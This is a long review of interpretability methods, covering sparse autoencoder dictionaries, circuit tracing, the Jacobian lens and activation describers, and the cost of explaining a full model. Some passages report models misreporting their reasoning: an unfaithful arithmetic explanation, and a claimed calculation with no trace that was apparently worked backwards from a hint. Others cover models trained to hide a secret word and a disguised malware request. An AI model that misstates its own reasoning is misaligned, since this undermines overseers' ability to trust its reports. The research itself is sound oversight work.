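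One feature responded to errors in code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero. It was active on the same kind of misspelling in three programming languages but not on a typing error in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. The description "errors in code" therefore predicts both when the feature is active and how changing it affects the model's output.

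This is strong evidence that some combinations of neurons have meanings people can state, but weaker evidence that all of them do, because Templeton and colleagues chose the features they studied in detail partly for being easy to interpret. Their tests mainly show that a feature's concept is present when the feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. In a random sample, however, features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

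The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own feature only if the dictionary has about a billion features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, and the other 65 percent of its features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

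Templeton and colleagues say it isn't clear what the "ground truth" objective for an SAE is. They can measure accuracy and sparsity, but both are stand-ins for what they want, a faithful and understandable description. They don't know how to weigh one against the other or how to recognise a good balance. A laboratory that bought more computing power could reduce the loss further, but it would not know how much closer that brought it to the features the model uses.

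### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If a model has one true set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the features of the two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions were similar. On a layer of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter language model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent.

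Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss features that are just as understandable as those it contains.

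Earlier results had suggested that features were more consistent between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training from two different starting points gave similar results. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies of GPT-2 in which more than 90 percent of features recurred, but these used smaller dictionaries and the penalty described above. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer kind of SAE, called TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. They confirmed that the older kind is more stable.

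Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75 percent of the others. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns, such as punctuation or particular strings of letters.

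Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features aren't simply noise. Different SAEs seem to divide the same region of the activation space in different ways, as two surveyors can describe the same field with differently angled grids. If so, the region is real, but the individual features depend partly on the SAE. This is plausible, although the region is large. By one measure, the unstable features fill about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones.

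The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from their figures of 75 and 42 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser rule for matching features, a smaller dictionary and a different model. Their results make it likely that the features that contribute most to a small model's output are reproducible. But Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and large models need large dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, so the effect of more computing power depends on whether it is used for larger dictionaries or longer training.

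### Splitting and absorption

Features also change when the dictionary grows. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their own best example is base64, a way of writing any computer file as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one feature for it and the next had three. One of these responded mainly to letters and another to digits. Nobody could at first see a rule for the third, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

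In this case the larger dictionary revealed a real distinction the researchers hadn't expected. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. If they are right, splitting is no more worrying than a map showing more streets at a larger scale, and a bigger budget would let researchers describe the features better.

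In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues found evidence against this picture by training SAEs on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries may therefore merge basic features into specific combinations, as well as separate broad features into basic ones.

The other finding is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A feature that seems to mean "starts with the letter L" may not activate on the word "lion", because a more specific "lion" feature already represents the initial L. Absorption lowers the penalty in the loss formula. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "lion" requires both. If two features are active at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" feature instead points along the sum of both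 directions, it can reconstruct the activations alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

The reconstruction is equally good, but the label "starts with L" now has exceptions that nobody would guess from it. Training for longer on the same loss would not correct this, because the misleading solution has a lower loss. The penalty causes the problem in this example, but researchers have also found absorption in SAEs trained without one.

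### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

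Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that, for several SAEs trained on GPT-2, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions considerably more than a random change of the same size did. The unexplained part therefore matters more than random noise would, because it evidently includes something the model uses.

Some of this error is only a matter of resources, since Templeton and colleagues found that the loss falls steadily and predictably with more computing power. But some of it comes from the method, because the penalty makes the SAE underestimate every active feature. If a feature's true strength is 1 and its direction has length 1, the SAE chooses the estimate f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9, and longer training doesn't correct it. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty, but they were the less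 stable kind in Paulo and Belrose's comparison.

### Features that are not directions

SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, along which a concept can be more or less present, but some concepts don't fit this. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, much as the modular addition network arranges numbers. Changing a position on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

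A circle takes up two dimensions and is easy for a person to understand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to cover it with separate directions, and many sets of directions work equally well. If the circle represents days, the SAE could use one feature for each day, four features that point north, south, east and west, or the same four turned by 20 degrees. Each set reconstructs the circle correctly, but no single feature represents the whole circle.

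Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and others (2026), who argue that for this reason we should expect SAEs trained from different starting values to represent such concepts with different features. On this account, instability shows that researchers are looking for units of the wrong shape, not that the model lacks meaningful units. Researchers can sometimes find the right shape by studying groups of related features, which is how Engels and colleagues found some of their circles. But a larger dictionary would only place more points around the circle.

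### Plausible features from random networks

A more basic objection is that SAEs may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Automated labelling still gave plausible descriptions of the features they found.

This is possible because even a random network keeps a lot of information about its input. The word "nature" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an SAE can find a feature for it even if the network does nothing useful with the word. A labelling method based only on when a feature is active will then give that feature a good score.

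Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023 by shuffling the parameters of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of most of the others. This is some evidence that training adds structure, although it depends on their own reading of the features. Their interventions are stronger evidence, since there is no reason to expect a feature in a random network to raise the probability of words that fit its apparent meaning. The objection therefore matters little for features that have passed an intervention test, but it weakens claims that a dictionary is mostly meaningful when those claims rely only on automated labels.

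### Comparison with simple probes

If an SAE has found the units a model uses, those units should be useful for practical tasks. The usual baseline is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction from labelled examples, such as texts with and without a grammatical error.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, concentrating on conditions that should favour SAEs, such as very few examples or wrong labels. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In the same year, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A probe on the ordinary activations did almost perfectly, while probes limited to SAE features did worse, especially on kinds of request missing from their training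 examples.

These results are evidence that dictionaries lose or scatter information that the model still has. They don't show that the features are meaningless, since a feature can have a clear meaning and still be less useful than a direction fitted to the task. Probes require someone to name the concept in advance. Templeton and colleagues argue that SAEs have the advantage of revealing concepts nobody thought to look for, such as the feature for internal conflict they found active just before a false answer. When they built probes from the same few examples they had used to pick out features, the probes were harder to interpret than the features and mostly worse at steering the model.

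The cost view, though, requires a dictionary that covers everything the model uses, so finding some unexpected concepts isn't enough. A dictionary that misses signs of harmful requests is incomplete.

### Which problems money would solve

Some of these problems would shrink with a larger budget, and others come from the method itself.

| Problem | Would more computing power remove it? |
|---|---|
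| Rare concepts have no feature | Yes, although the amount needed may be enormous |
| Automated labels are inaccurate | Partly, since better models write better labels |
| Part of the activations remains unexplained | Partly, but the underestimation caused by the penalty would remain |
| Features differ between training runs | Not with present methods, because larger dictionaries overlap less |
| Specific features absorb general ones | No, because the loss rewards it |
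| Some concepts aren't single directions | No, it takes a dictionary with units of another shape |
| Random networks give plausible features | No, but comparing with a random network and intervening are affordable safeguards |
| Nobody knows what the ideal dictionary should optimise | No |

The last problem makes the others harder to solve, because without an agreed objective, researchers can't easily tell whether a new kind of dictionary is an improvement. On present evidence, many features have definite meanings, but no one has established that a whole model can be broken down into such units. This is at least partly because researchers lack a method for doing it. Nothing here shows that a complete set of meaningful units is impossible, and several of the defects already have partial remedies.

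Gerasimov and colleagues offer one remedy for instability. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. This dictionary was more stable and, after brief further training, reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, at least for GPT-2. The method needs more computing power, since it involves training several SAEs, but it also depended on a new idea about how to use them.

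### Taking apart the parameters

A more radical proposal is to divide up the network's parameters instead of its activations. In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the parameters into components that add up to the originals. Training makes each component as simple as possible and ensures that only a few are needed for any one input.

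In the two-neuron network, one such component could contain the three parameters used to compute h2 and the weight of −2 from h2 to the output. This component is necessary only for the input (1, 1).

The components add up to the whole network, so they leave none of its parameters unexplained. They also describe what the network does, not just what its activations contain, so researchers are less likely to mistake a pattern in the text for a mechanism. But the method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and researchers first tested it on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more robust version that needs less computation, again tested on small networks. A component can also be mathematically simple without having a meaning that a person can state.

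### A small part that corresponds to words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and others at Anthropic started from words and calculated which direction inside the model corresponds to each one, instead of training a dictionary and labelling it afterwards.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the model's present and future output. A single prompt would mix this up with the needs of that prompt, so they average the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is the residual stream and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn the final stream into scores for tokens, then, apart from a rescaling step, the lens calculates

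scores = W · J · h

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the current activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can form.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose a sport and then name it. "Soccer" had a high score just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

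They then tested whether other directions would have worked as well. For each concept, they recorded the model's typical activations when asked about it and split them into a part inside the J-space, which made up only about 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and the remainder. They repeated the exchange with each part, adjusted to the same strength, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

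| What they exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The directions calculated for the words themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept's activations inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept's activations | 5% |

When the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, its success rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that a small part of the activations controls what the model can name. The researchers also calculate the directions instead of training a dictionary that could come out differently each time. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an openly available model.

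The directions have definite meanings partly because the researchers looked only for patterns that correspond to words. They found that the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using its J-space lost the ability to do more complex reasoning but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, so the remaining variation also supports some of the model's abilities.

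Another experiment shows how the two parts can differ. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" wasn't among the lens's top readings. That word did appear there when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. The model used the grammatical category both times, but the researchers could read it as a word only when the task required naming it.

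The lens has limits that better versions may reduce. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. A word also gives only a rough idea of what an activation does, just as a list of key terms gives only a rough idea of an argument.

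## Tracing activations in large language models

Circuit tracing tests the fourth premise of the cost argument, that explaining a model's parts adds up to explaining the whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which works out how features influence one another as a model produces a single token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

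### From a model to a graph

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

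a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training sets the tables of numbers E and D, balancing accuracy against sparsity as it does for an SAE. JumpReLU works like ReLU but keeps a feature at zero until its total passes a threshold. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

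*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to rediscover the same feature repeatedly, making one signal look like several. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the path from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

The researchers then replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time can't explain the original model.

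For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They add back the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output at every layer and token, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original, so the matching output is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

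With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another involves only multiplication and addition, and the researchers can draw it as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible output tokens. A connection's strength is the sending node's activation times a weight. In the two-neuron network, for the input (1, 1), h1 sends 2·1 = 2 to the output and h2 sends 1·(−2) = −2, for a total of 0. In a language model's graph, the strengths of the connections into each feature also add up exactly to the total that determines its activation.

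The parts of a graph therefore add up by construction. This leaves open how much of the sum comes from parts that people can interpret, and whether the original model computes its answer the same way.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output. The table shows the effect of removing them from the graph for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important influences that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed nodes.

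| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person then labels the remaining features and groups those that play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

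Finally, the researchers test the graph's predictions by intervening on groups of features in the original model.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

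The graph showed the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated a group that causes the model to name a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together activated "say Austin" features. The graph also showed a shortcut operating alongside this route, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers then intervened on the original model. They suppressed a group of features by setting each one's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger change than setting it to zero.

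| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

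The last result is the strongest evidence that the model did not only recall a memorised answer to the question about Dallas. If it had, changing the state would not have produced the matching capital. The researchers had found the "California" features in a separate prompt about Oakland, and the Dallas prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento. Similar exchanges with places that are not U.S. states also changed the answer, but some needed a stronger intervention.

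For this prompt, then, the explained parts together give a useful explanation of the output. That explanation is still simplified and leaves out how much the shortcut contributed. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The other case compares what a model does with what it reports. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. The graph showed two main routes that run in parallel:

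- A rough route combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92".
- An exact route handles only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates "the sum ends in 5".

If the rough route narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues call features that respond to particular pairs of inputs "lookup table" features, and they show why the model needs them. Before its threshold applies, a feature's total is the sum of one contribution from each number. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

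The interventions mostly supported the two routes. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened while the rough route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which route would break but not always the resulting answer, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such exact figures.

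When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method, which is the one taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such examples to follow. The graph may miss part of the computation, which could conceivably include a carrying step, but the interventions show that the model relies on routes its explanation leaves out. Asking a model how it works is therefore easier than tracing its activations but can't replace it.

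### Success rates and hours of work

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research for a figure of about 35 percent, but the original figure is a quarter. The original figure is also an impression rather than a measurement, since the researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying.

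According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that each circuit takes a few hours of effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Money can reduce this part of the problem. Anthropic released its tracing software for openly available models in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), so more people can do the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) proposes a way to automate reading the graphs. But more readers alone would not help with the other three quarters of prompts, where the graph often doesn't contain the answer.

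Pafla and colleagues argue that because people choose the labels and groups, researchers may put human concepts into the model and then treat them as discoveries. Labels can be wrong even for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", and corrected this only because they could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They expect labels to be much less precise for topics such as refusing harmful requests, where nobody can list all the cases. Interventions reduce this risk, however. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, and intervening on a group that existed only in the researchers' minds would be unlikely to change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

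### Larger transcoders help and hurt

Error nodes have no incoming connections and cannot be interpreted, so a path traced back to one stops there. In an example graph from a transcoder with 10 million features, tokens and features supplied about 80 percent of the important influences, and error nodes supplied the rest. By a stricter measure, which counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt, the graph accounted for 61 percent.

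Tracing works less well on unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal.

Larger transcoders leave less unexplained, though with diminishing returns. The biggest improvement came from replacing separate transcoders for each layer with a cross-layer transcoder, which raised the score on the stricter measure for that example from 37 to 61 percent with the same number of features. A cross-layer transcoder has more parameters, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it did at least as well as the separate ones for the same amount of training compute.

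Spending more on a larger transcoder also makes feature splitting worse, because the features become more specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. People can group these specific features by hand, but this takes labour and probably loses information.

The most serious difficulty is that a graph may describe the replacement model rather than the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this and found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect). When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1). The discrepancies grew over further layers,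 and eventually the sizes of the effects were barely related.

This is direct evidence against taking premise 4 for granted. Each step can be roughly right while a long chain of steps is wrong, much as small errors in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues combined into a useless guarantee. With larger transcoders, the directions became slightly less accurate and the sizes much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training a transcoder to respond to interventions as the original does. That might work better, but it would require a new training objective, not just a larger training run.

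The tests on individual graphs are also easier to pass than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed many features at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Within that range, their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, as in the Dallas case.

### Attention and silent features

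The method holds attention fixed, so it records what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" next, and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

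Later work has partly closed this gap. An attention score depends on features at two tokens, so researchers can divide it among pairs of features, one from each token. In July 2025 Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, including in multiple-choice questions. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is about 55,000 for every attention head if 235 features are active at each of the two tokens. Most pairs will contribute little, and a computer can rank them, so for some prompts the obstacle is now largely expense rather than the lack of a method.

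Features that matter because they are inactive are harder to find. In the two-neuron network, for example, h2 is zero for the input (0, 1) and sends nothing to the output, so an attribution graph would contain only h1. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the network counts its inputs, which is wrong for (1, 1).

On any given prompt, millions of a language model's features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it declines to answer. After the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

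Comparing prompts about known and unknown people revealed the silent features. This method works if someone already suspects which comparison will be informative. Ameisen and colleagues suggest deleting active features one at a time to see which silent ones become active. Such a search would take more computation and could still miss a feature that stays silent until two others are both deleted.

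### One explained prompt

Each graph explains the model's prediction of one token after one prompt. For the prompt about Michael Jordan, for example, the graph shows two routes to "basketball" in the 18-layer test model. One runs from "plays" and "sport" and favours the names of sports in general, while the other runs from Jordan's name and favours basketball. The first route probably also operates when the prompt names another athlete, but this graph can't establish that.

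Even prompts with the same meaning can give different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features that seemed to serve all three languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

It is also hard to interpret the absence of a feature. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

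Researchers can reach a general claim by examining many prompts. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active far beyond arithmetic exercises, for instance in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, although it doesn't explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

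The alternative is to study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections made sense. It mostly failed elsewhere because millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even if the two are never active together. For example, one feature makes the test model name a game, but many of its strongest weights connect it to features with no visible relation to games.

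Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together removes much of this clutter. But it also hides suppression, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it. More data would improve the statistics but would not solve that problem.

### Long reasoning and agents

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning has its own graph, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. At one hour per graph, reading the graphs for 3,000 tokens would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Even if only five tokens mattered to a conclusion, and each independently had a one in four chance of yielding a satisfying graph, the chance that all five did would be about one in a thousand.

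Researchers can trace short stretches of a model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate steps matched the steps it wrote down. When it had to calculate the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Anthropic says that tracing reasoning of thousands of words will require improving both the method and the way people make sense of its results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still describes models' reasoning as something "we cannot yet trace".

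Agents, models that take a series of actions and read the results, add a further difficulty. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that operates websites, built on the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model received a list of possible actions at every step, but in about a third of 2,071 cases it chose one that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

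They tried several standard tools, though not attribution graphs. Adjusting the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed most involved corrected at most 8.9 percent of the invalid actions. Existing SAEs contained no interpretable features that explained the errors. But a linear probe, given one valid and one invalid action, could tell them apart 80 percent of the time before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the invalid actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones.

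The probe didn't explain why the model invents a search box, though. It also lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions, so it had probably picked up something tied to the format.

Researchers usually find circuits by comparing two runs that differ in only one respect, and Aghzal and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this method. For the Dallas prompt, it means replacing one city. For an agent, Aghzal and colleagues deleted the valid action it had chosen, but the agent then chose an invalid action in only 38 percent of cases. After one different action, the agent also received different pages in the two runs, so they were no longer comparable. The source of the information also varied. Scrambling the list of actions often changed nothing, because in half of the valid steps the model had used the same value before and could take it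 from its history.

This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of failure. SAEs trained on agents' activity might do better, which would make this limitation a cost problem. But nobody has a general way to build fair comparisons for a system whose situation changes with every action, and running more of the old comparisons would not produce one.

### Models that describe activations in words

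Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about activations, without building a graph. Barez and colleagues' survey includes this method, called LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in December 2024. To create training examples, Pan and colleagues give a model an instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and record its activations afterwards. The model being trained sees only these activations and learns to answer questions about the instruction.

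In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained such describers, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks. They tested them on models that conceal information, including one trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracles could often name the word, although they had not been trained on activations from a model with this kind of additional training. They outperformed every other method compared on three of four such tests, and more varied training data improved their performance.

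These tests are convincing because the researchers planted the secret and so knew the right answer. When nobody knows the answer, a description is much harder to check. In September 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found that several tests from earlier work were too easy, because a language model could pass them with only the input text and no activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than in the model whose activations it was describing.

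Changing a model's activations provides a stricter check. In November 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to predict, among other things, how an answer would change if someone replaced certain activations. A computer can test such a prediction by making the replacement and comparing the result. The models made useful predictions about new cases, and they were generally better at describing their own computations than other models' computations.

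Once trained, a describer takes little compute to query, and it doesn't need a dictionary of features. But a description such as "the model has the word 'moon' in mind" covers only what is present at one point, not how the model got there or what it will do next. To explain an output, someone would have to connect many such descriptions and test every connection, which is the same work that makes attribution graphs slow. The describer is also a large neural network that nobody can fully explain, so each description needs a check that doesn't depend on the describer.

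## What a full explanation would cost

If the cost view is right and researchers already have every procedure they need, they could estimate the cost of explaining a whole model by adding up the costs of finding the features, storing activations, labelling and linking the features, and checking the results.

Our example is a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, 100 layers and a residual stream of 8,000 numbers per token. If an AI chip does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a dollar buys about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training this model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $17.5 million.

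### Finding the features

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were orders of magnitude too small, even for the single layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model did. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

Researchers have since published smaller dictionaries that cover many layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with more than 30 million features in total. Training them took over 20 percent of the computing used for GPT-3, or about 15 percent of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, according to Google DeepMind (2024). At the assumed price, that much computing would cost roughly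 $175,000. But these dictionaries average about 75,000 features each, while Anthropic's largest had 34 million for one layer.

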